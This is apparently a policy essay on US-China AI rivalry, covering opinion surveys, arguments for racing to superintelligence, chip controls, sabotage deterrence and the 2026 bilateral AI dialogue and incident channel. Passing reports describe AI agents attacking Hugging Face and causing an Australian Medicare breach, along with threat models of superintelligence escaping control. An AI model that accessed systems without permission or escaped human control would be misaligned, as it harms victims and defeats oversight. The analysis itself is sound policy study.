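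People may support strict rules at home without supporting cooperation with a rival. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to measuring support for cooperation with an experiment on 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. This let Lundgren and Tallberg estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

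Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Making it international rather than national added only about 3 points. People in five countries preferred international regulation, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Support for international rules was strongest overall for military AI, but Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for it.

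This is discouraging, since the United States and China are the two countries whose cooperation matters most. Lundgren and Tallberg connect the result with the two countries' positions as the dominant AI powers, which is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The proposals also never mentioned a race or named a rival. People who dislike international bodies might still welcome a direct agreement between Washington and Beijing, and people who support such bodies might oppose one.

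Other evidence that Americans favour cooperation is mostly about working with allies and friendly countries. In Gallup's survey, 42 per cent wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of such countries, 19 per cent with a few close allies and 14 per cent alone. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who named an institution or said no oversight was necessary, more than half chose either a multinational partnership, which need not include China, or a partnership between government and business.

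Americans seem much more doubtful about China itself. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74 per cent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. The people Zhang and Dafoe surveyed in 2018 were less pessimistic. On average, they saw a 48 per cent chance that the United States and China could cooperate on making AI's goals match human values, and a 40 per cent chance that they could cooperate on preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties. The questions differed, though, and it is easier to imagine cooperating with a government than to trust it to keep a promise.

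Surveys inside China are rare. The China Brief article reports its own April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Of these students, 60.7 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 25.7 per cent agreed. Only 17 per cent thought that AI could eventually threaten the human race, so fear of extinction can't be the main reason most students disagreed.

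Students at the country's two most elite universities are a poor guide to public opinion. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, and supporting cooperation is also the government's position. The results don't necessarily conflict with Lundgren and Tallberg's, because a person can believe that safety requires cooperation with the US government and still want the Chinese government to write the rules that Chinese companies follow.

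### Would a change in public opinion reach the negotiators?

Voters have more influence over AI policy at home than over talks between governments. They elect the lawmakers who decide on safety rules, and they can obstruct data centre construction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent of Americans oppose new data centres in their area and 21 per cent support them. By contrast, officials can set up a line for reporting AI accidents without a public vote, and most people will probably never hear of it. Chinese leaders don't have to win competitive elections.

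Many people also have no settled view of the rivalry. In Pew's survey, a third were not sure which country was more advanced in AI, 36 per cent said China, and only 12 per cent said the United States. A president therefore has a lot of freedom in how he presents an agreement. But he could not easily use Scott Bessent's argument that America is able to negotiate because it is winning, since few Americans think it is. Many people elsewhere also think China is ahead. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities hold this view in 11 of 15 countries.

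Public opinion could matter more if the two governments wanted a binding treaty. The US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority, and opponents could remind senators how few of their voters trust Beijing to comply. Race framing might help to block an agreement that diplomats could otherwise have secured.

In 2019 Zhang and Dafoe observed that public opinion had not shaped much of the debate about AI, but they expected its influence to grow, as it had in immigration and trade. That influence has grown slowly, at least in the White House. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent of Republicans favoured keeping safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, yet President Trump dismissed calls for new guardrails in September 2026. He may have judged that few Republicans would change their vote over the issue.

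AI policymakers' preferences may also differ from the public's. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs with respondents who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker, but the groups did not differ significantly on international rules. If officials resemble the first group, national polls will overstate how much officials value safety. Samm Sacks's remark that the word "China" gets things done was about Washington, so an experiment with congressional staff might reveal more about race framing than another poll of voters.

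## Would the world be safer if one side won?

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. So do some people who take its dangers very seriously, because they think the safest way to develop superintelligence is for democratic countries to do it first, well ahead of China. If they are right, calling AI development a race is a useful warning that may be worth some loss of cooperation.

### The case for getting well ahead

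Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the argument most forcefully in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

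Aschenbrenner thinks something similar could happen even to a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find its submarines, tiny drones might sabotage its missiles before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He fears what the Chinese Communist Party would do with such power. A ruler whose soldiers and police were perfectly obedient machines would have little to fear from the coups and uprisings that past dictators had to worry about.

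The argument is persuasive largely because of this permanence. A country can recover from losing a market, and sometimes from losing a war. If it could never recover from a rival's superintelligence, even a modest chance of a rival building one would justify a lot of effort to prevent it.

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. He thinks developers may need to delay for, say, six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control their systems. A country two years ahead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would fall four months behind, so it probably wouldn't delay.

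He considers a safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see the danger of falling behind. He wants the leader to impose safety rules on everyone else, as he says America did with nuclear weapons by offering help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for promises not to build bombs. But the Soviet Union already had the bomb by then, and it helped to create the nuclear rules. The precedent suggests that a leader can restrain weaker countries, but it gives much less reason to think a leader can restrain a rival that is nearly as strong.

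Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". In what he called an "entente", a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and gain military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its adversaries preferred accepting its terms to competing. Katzke and Futerman quote his hope for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left America without an equal.

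An offer to share the benefits could make losing more tolerable, and in some formal models that is enough to stop the side that is behind from gambling. But Chinese and Russian officials might reasonably hear "eternal 1991" as a threat. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark says some people privately call the entente strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He thinks the strategy would harm American security whatever one's view of China.

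In 2026 Amodei paid more attention to what the winners might do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", in which he doubts that our political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. According to The Decoder, his main demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. By September he was calling for slower AI development while still asking Washington to restrict chip sales to China. These positions are consistent if the purpose of a lead over China is to allow more time for safety.

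### Do chip controls preserve the lead?

Training the largest models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to those chips and to the equipment for making them. With fewer and worse chips, Chinese laboratories would probably have to train smaller models and run fewer experiments, so American laboratories could stay ahead even if Chinese researchers were just as good.

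Aschenbrenner did not expect this to be enough. In 2024 he estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip had two to three times worse performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. Matching a $100 billion American computing cluster would then cost China $200 billion to $300 billion. A government that thought its survival was at stake might pay that, if its factories could make enough chips. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit, and China had built roughly as much new generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

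He thought America's main advantage would be better algorithms, which might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But he thought Chinese spies could easily steal them. If so, chip controls without secure laboratories would protect only part of the lead.

The Commerce Department estimated that DeepSeek was still only about eight months behind after more than three years of chip controls. Aschenbrenner hoped for a much larger gap of two years, though the gap might have been even smaller without the controls. Kwan Yee Ng's point that Chinese laboratories lack the chips to rely entirely on scale suggests that the controls do slow them down. But a laboratory that distils an American model benefits from computing that somebody else paid for, and a ban on selling chips does not prevent this.

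People also read the same evidence in opposite ways. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, describe the alarm in Washington when DeepSeek's R1 matched recent American reasoning models. Amodei replied that R1 was on the same curve of progress as other models, but he also cited it as a reason to tighten export controls. No Chinese model could count as evidence against the controls if a weak one is taken to show that they work and a strong one that they should be tighter.

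The US government has not applied the controls consistently either. Rendall and colleagues note that it loosened them repeatedly, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and infer that the government has not always acted as if it were racing. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviews the forecasts in "Situational Awareness" and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. The looser controls are one way events diverged from what Aschenbrenner expected.

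The United States tightened its chip export controls again in November 2026. Researchers could compare how quickly Chinese models improve under looser and tighter controls, which would be better evidence of the controls' effect than the size of the gap between American and Chinese models at any one time. They would need to allow for a delay, because laboratories can keep using chips they already have. They would also need to consider the drawbacks, since controls can increase China's hostility and encourage it to make its own chips.

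### When the prize makes the race self-defeating

Katzke and Futerman accept two beliefs held by people who want to race, but argue that these beliefs are reasons not to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

If American superintelligence would let Washington disarm China, Chinese leaders who understood this might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid that danger. China might not realise what was coming, but then it wouldn't be racing, and America would have no reason to race against it. America might hide the project, but the data centres and electricity it needed would make that very hard. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be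 too close to leave any time for safety.

Better security does not remove the problem. If China can steal American models, American spending helps it keep up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

It is unclear whether China would take that risk. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a crisis more dangerous because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

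Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects one country to gain a decisive advantage should raise their estimate of the chance of losing control of superintelligence, though they don't estimate that chance themselves. To get that far ahead of every rival, the country's AI would probably have to improve extremely fast. Methods that controlled one system might then fail on the next, with almost no time to develop better ones.

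The last danger they describe is that a company, project leader or security agency controlling a system able to defeat foreign armies would also have an enormous advantage over the rest of its own country. An American victory could therefore destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect, particularly if the project had been rushed and secret. This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, who wants to rely on America's constitutional tradition but whose plan would put it under a strain it has never faced.

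None of this applies to people who only want American companies to stay ahead, such as David Sacks. Katzke and Futerman said in 2024 that the dominant view in American politics was still that the United States should seek a general technological advantage, and that this need not involve a race to superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman are also more optimistic about a treaty than Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two of the specialists they rely on. Vaynman and Volpe had argued that states can control a technology most easily when its military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and it is not yet part of the wider economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions because it would need exceptionally large data centres. But in the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian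 and military uses are often identical. A treaty limited to the largest projects might avoid this problem, at least until smaller data centres can do the same work.

### What the payoffs leave out

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs they think advocates of racing have in mind and revise them in three steps:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
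| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A mutual race risks catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

With the last set of numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. If joint restraint were worth 4, that chance would have to be more than one in two, and if it were worth 3, the state would never do better by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters much. Even so, their conclusion depends heavily on the last step, which is the one a critic who doubts that cooperation would work has the most reason to reject.

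In another respect, their table understates their case. They argue that a race endangers even the winner, but they don't reduce the value of racing alone to reflect that danger. If racing alone were worth 2, the game would be a stag hunt even with joint restraint at 3, and a state would need to be just over 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back before doing so itself.

They expect a race to be dangerous mostly because of time pressure. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests also become much less useful, because finding out that a model is dangerous helps only if the developer can stop without falling too far behind.

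Advocates can reply that more capable AI will help with safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that it may help, but point out that keeping AI obedient would not prevent a dictator from misusing it or a rival from attacking first. Laws and institutions also take time to adapt, however good the technology is.

They leave open whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they don't think any rival is that determined. Racing might persuade the rival to start. A forum post called *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that "Situational Awareness" makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. There is some circumstantial evidence for this, since the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI five months after the essay, though the commissioners could have reached that view without it.

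### Is a close race a reason to stop?

Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Running might be sensible for someone who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts at the beginning, but if both start at the beginning, they should agree to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if China has caught up, the United States has more reason to seek a truce.

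Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −30 and a truce is worth 0. A state with a 95 per cent chance of winning gains 8 on average by racing, while one with an even chance loses 10. Each state should prefer a truce if its chance of winning is below 75 per cent, so both will want one only if neither is a clear favourite.

A big lead might make China more eager to negotiate, but it would also give the United States less reason to accept limits on itself. Aschenbrenner is still right that a close race is dangerous if a truce fails, and several formal models support this claim.

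Goldstein and Salib also consider a race with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before. AI that is 5 per cent better might make a state 5 per cent more likely to win a war, while AI that is 10 per cent better might make it 20 per cent more likely. They say that evenly matched competitors gain little from their first steps, which the other side can match anyway. But a state that looks further ahead may value a small early gain because larger ones could follow.

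They propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, in which the two countries would share control and profits equally. If the laboratory stayed at the frontier, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time. Each government would still need to be confident that the other had no better system in secret.

### How large a lead would be decisive?

If a century of military progress took ten years, a lead of two to three years would equal the 20 to 30 years between the two sides in the Gulf War. The present lead of about eight months would equal less than seven years. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be enough if AI improved itself very quickly, so the dispute is partly about how fast AI would improve itself.

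Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could protect its forces with decoys, unpredictable movements and systems cut off from outside networks. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and a few surviving missiles could destroy its cities. This seems a strong objection to any plan to disarm China. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence might invent methods we can't imagine. It would be difficult to base a policy on that possibility, even though it is hard to refute.

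Karl Mueller, a contributor to the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. If Chinese officials thought America was about to neutralise their missiles, they might attack even though Fearon was right.

Keeping a long lead may also be difficult, because a thief who copies a finished model could erase years of advantage at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that leading AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means they can keep out the best-equipped states.

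Rendall and colleagues treat being overtaken as one of the main dangers of a race, along with war and loss of control. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers' agreement is not independent support. But Aschenbrenner gives reason for the same worry when he writes that China will become a formidable competitor "if and when" it wakes up to AGI. If he is right, America has a strong interest in not alerting China, and loud talk of a race is a mistake even for people who want to win. He would answer that rapid progress and enormous investments will alert Beijing whatever Americans say.

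### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

The case for one side having a lead depends on that side being willing to give some of it up. President Trump cited America's lead when he called off the signing of the May 2026 executive order, even though the order's voluntary reviews would have taken at most 90 days, far less than a six-month halt. His decision is imperfect evidence of what other presidents would do, because he also thinks people exaggerate the dangers, and a president who feared losing control of AI might decide differently.

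Rendall and colleagues note that the administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe. Even a leading country that wanted to slow down might not know how much time it had, because it would have to guess how far its rival had got. If it overestimated its lead, it could lose first place, so a cautious government might decide not to slow down.

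Competition inside the United States makes it even harder to use a national lead for safety. A two-year American lead over China would not help a company whose nearest American rival was two weeks behind. The government would have to bind all its leading companies with rules or take over the work, as Aschenbrenner expected it to. The politicians who talk most about beating China have often opposed such rules. Race framing can therefore undermine the strategy of using a lead for safety, even though that strategy seems to need the framing most.

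### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative to both racing rivals and trusting them in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). They called it mutually assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Each state would deter its rivals from trying to build superintelligence by threatening to disrupt any attempt, first by covert sabotage or open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres.

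Deterrence of this kind is attractive because states would not have to believe each other's promises, and sabotage might cost less than an endless race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also worry that, to avoid coming second, officials in a race would accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time, but they doubt it could last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a state build superintelligence without relying on a few huge data centres that a rival could target. Cyberattacks may also be too weak, since states have rarely used them to do severe and precise damage even in wartime. A leader needs better company security to stop rivals from stealing its models, but that security would also make sabotage harder, and a rival might be left able to threaten only missile strikes.

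The threat also works only if everybody understands it. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence may not expect its rival to bomb a data centre, and so may carry on building. An attacker could also choose the wrong building or misread an ordinary project as a dangerous one. Mueller adds that covert attacks are hard to deter by threatening retaliation, because victims may not know who carried them out. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes it easy to imagine a government mistaking an accident for sabotage.

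States could combine threats with reassurance, for example by letting rivals see that a project was staying below an agreed limit. That would make deterrence safer, but it would require much of the cooperation that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped to do without.

### When would racing be the lesser danger?

Estimates of the chance of losing control of AI differ widely. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such an AI need not be superintelligent or succeed in taking power, so the figure does not estimate the chance of catastrophe. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that it did not exist.

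Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing would be rational. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of its own superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that, if it holds back, China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If American leaders consider these two outcomes equally bad, they will build a superintelligence. They should hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, or if hurrying raised the risk from their own project to 30 per cent.

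The answer also depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Suppose China's system had the same 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and Chinese dominance were a third as bad as such an escape. Holding back would then be as bad as an 8 per cent chance of losing control, while building would carry a 10 per cent chance. People who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about racing because some fear the Chinese government more than others do.

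Whichever view is right, a leading country could reduce the danger by sharing what it learns about controlling AI. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American officials could see, even without trusting Moscow, that they were safer if nobody could fire a Soviet missile without permission.

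## What have rival governments agreed while competing?

The United States gave up very little by telling the Soviet Union about permissive action links, and doing so made both countries safer. Since 2023, the American and Chinese governments have reached several modest agreements of this kind on AI. They have accepted that AI could do catastrophic harm, that people must control the use of nuclear weapons, and that each government should be able to warn the other of a serious incident. None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI system either country may build. American officials talked about a race for much of this time, so this period is a rough test of whether such talk prevents agreement.

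### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023 Britain invited governments and AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to study the dangers together and to develop policies at home. The declaration set no limits or deadlines and gave nobody inspection powers.

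Governments kept the promise to study the dangers by backing an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, published in January 2025. China was one of the 30 countries that nominated advisers to it. But practical work on testing began without China. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of mostly Western governments agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

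Two weeks later President Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI. The two delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 with different priorities. They issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi did better in Lima that November, when they agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was probably the easiest agreement to reach on military AI, because neither leader had any reason to hand that decision to a machine. The agreement is very hard to verify, since outsiders cannot see how another country's command system works, and it does not cover AI that advises the person who decides. A president with a few minutes to respond to a reported attack might rely heavily on a computer's assessment and still be formally in control.

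### Paris, Shanghai and the United Nations

About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, which is clearly race framing. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, that the statement did too little to clarify global governance or deal with national security. China's signature is also weak evidence of restraint, because the statement contained little about the catastrophic dangers that governments had recognised at Bletchley and required nothing difficult.

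That July China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. He said China would share its experience and products with other countries, particularly poorer ones. The organisation could help governments adopt AI and agree on technical standards, but Li did not propose that it restrain frontier developers. It could also help China compete, because countries that learn to use Chinese models may later buy Chinese technology. Three days earlier, the White House had called in its action plan for countering Chinese influence in international bodies that govern AI.

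The two countries had found it easier to work together at the United Nations in 2024. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March and a Chinese one on building AI capacity in July, and each government supported the other's. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. Both cover only civilian AI, and neither can give orders to a government or a company. In September the Trump administration told the Security Council that it rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

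Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that in September 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for the UN to have a central role in governing AI. He also welcomed direct talks with Washington. By then, those talks had made more progress than the two countries' work in larger groups.

### How AI joined the trade talks

Those direct talks grew out of a trade dispute. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, they approved a truce under which the United States lowered its tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent and China suspended for a year its latest restrictions on exports of processed rare earths. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reports that Xi also suggested working together on issues including AI, telephone fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases.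 The White House's response was unclear.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced a board to manage trade in non-sensitive goods and another to discuss investment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also announced that the two countries would start talks on AI, but these had no formal structure until September. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led trade consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had agreed to set up an AI dialogue under the existing arrangements for trade talks and had already held the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

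Xi arrived at the White House the next day and said that the two countries had both the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump had said before the meeting that AI would be a major topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* At the summit, the two governments confirmed the dialogue and added an incident channel through which each could warn the other when an AI system did something dangerous. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

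Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reports that on 29 September, five days after the welcome ceremony for Xi, Trump said he did not want to govern AI together with Xi, because this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. Trump seems to have thought that he could agree to exchange warnings without agreeing to shared rules. That distinction is reasonable, but it may be hard to maintain once officials have to decide which accidents their companies must report.

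### What each government says the dialogue is for

The official US and Chinese accounts of the September agreement, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are short and nearly identical. Each government says the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and that there will be a channel for incidents. The US account uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese account uses "AI".

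According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to use the American term, "superintelligence". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the intelligence sound fake. World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* reports that China's foreign ministry said it valued and respected the American wording. The ministry nevertheless kept writing "AI". The difference probably does no harm while both sides mean AI in general. But specialists usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that nobody has yet built, and a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could claim that the agreement covered only those systems.

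In September Bessent mentioned two topics for discussion, AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to people outside governments. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and ways of keeping human judgment in command.

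The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the prepared text of Bessent's speech and reports his warning that "our interests will not always coincide". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds his argument that two major countries should show how to combine competition with responsible leadership. The speech was friendlier than most of what Bessent has said about Chinese AI, perhaps because his audience wanted better relations and he was about to leave for China.

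The fullest Chinese account is unofficial. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media channel run by the state broadcaster CCTV, spoke to people involved in the negotiations. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* sets out three subjects for the November session, with surprisingly detailed proposals.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Next session after September | By November | In November |
| Main dangers mentioned | Uncontrollable agents; weapons capabilities reaching non-state actors | Models that escape or go badly out of control; threats to public safety; deepfakes |
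| Practical work | Compare ways of testing models before release | Define and grade risks; settle what each side must report and how fast |
| Other countries | Trump opposes "globalist regulation" | More countries should have a say, with the UN at the centre |

Loss of control is the most promising subject for the dialogue because it appears on both governments' lists. Terrorism does not appear in the Chinese account, though Chinese officials may well regard it as part of public safety. The two governments disagree most about whether to involve other countries. If China insists on including them, Trump may see the dialogue as a route to the international regulation he has rejected.

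### What should trigger a warning?

An incident channel needs a rule about when to use it. Paul Triolo's example, an agent that gets into online systems without permission, would set the threshold low. According to VOA, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be higher, at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach in Australia would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

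A low threshold would produce many trivial warnings, which officials might start to ignore. With a high threshold, the governments might learn nothing from small accidents before a large one happened. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues that without reports there will be no record of cases to show how the risks are changing. To avoid both problems, the governments could send urgent warnings about serious harm and exchange a list of smaller incidents every few months.

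Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. After an accident, the country that made the system knows most about it and can warn the other. Deliberate attacks are harder to handle, because a government that ordered one will not report it. If criminals were responsible, the victim might have to ask the other government for help, even though that government may employ hackers itself. Sisson thinks any incident that affects nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

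Neither government can report an AI incident it does not know about. Triolo says both would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then need technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation while the federal government moved more slowly. California can require companies to report to it, but the federal government decides what to share with China.

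OpenAI took weeks to discover the Australian breach, and Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In cases like these, the American government would have had no warning to send. A Chinese victim could still have used the channel to ask whether an American company had lost control of something. Such questions could be as useful as warnings, particularly in the first hours, when officials are deciding whether they are under attack.

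A government also has reasons to stay silent. A warning is embarrassing, and it may reveal how capable a secret system is or which of the other side's networks have weak defences. Suppose a warning does the government that sends it 1 unit of harm, but removes a 5 per cent chance that the victim will mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. If retaliation would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm from silence is 5 units, and the government should send the warning. If the incident is so small that retaliation would do only 10 units of harm, the expected harm from silence is 0.5 units, and the government will probably say nothing. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how self-interest could make the channel work for serious accidents and fail for minor ones.

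The Chinese proposal to attach consequences to failing to report an incident is interesting but would be hard to enforce, because the other side would have to discover the incident itself and then show that the government responsible had known about it. Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange well enough.

Officials had made few of these decisions public before the Shenzhen summit. The Greek site InfoCom noted in September that the White House had not given a starting date for the channel or defined which incidents or information it would cover. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

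### Was there a session in November?

The first session took place in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry. Some reports call the November session the first, and Yeni Şafak attributes that claim to the American administration. But the White House wrote in September that the "next exchange" would take place by November, which fits the Chinese account better. The disagreement may only be about whether a discussion during trade talks counts as a session.

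The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next session and were preparing online and in person. On 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described it as due that month, so Caixin evidently did not count the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen five days earlier as that session. It is unclear whether officials met on 27 November. A delay of a few weeks would matter less than a meeting where they failed to define an incident.

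Trump and Xi will have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi plans to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### New chip controls, then a hug

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent time on them in foreign data centres. The new interim rule restricts this remote access and requires closer checks on chip exports to several other countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although Commerce issued it. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue with China, had therefore just helped to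 cut China's access to computing power.

The rule did not end the sale of less advanced chips. Bessent said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's H200, which China can buy under licence. He said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they wanted to develop their own chips.

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi also told business leaders in Shenzhen that Asia-Pacific economies should coordinate more closely on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

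Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing blamed the new controls on divisions inside the American government and wanted to stay on good terms with the president to stop the controls spreading. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes her as saying that "Trump is Xi's best option". If she is right, Beijing's warmth towards Trump was partly a response to the chip controls and does not show that China had stopped minding them.

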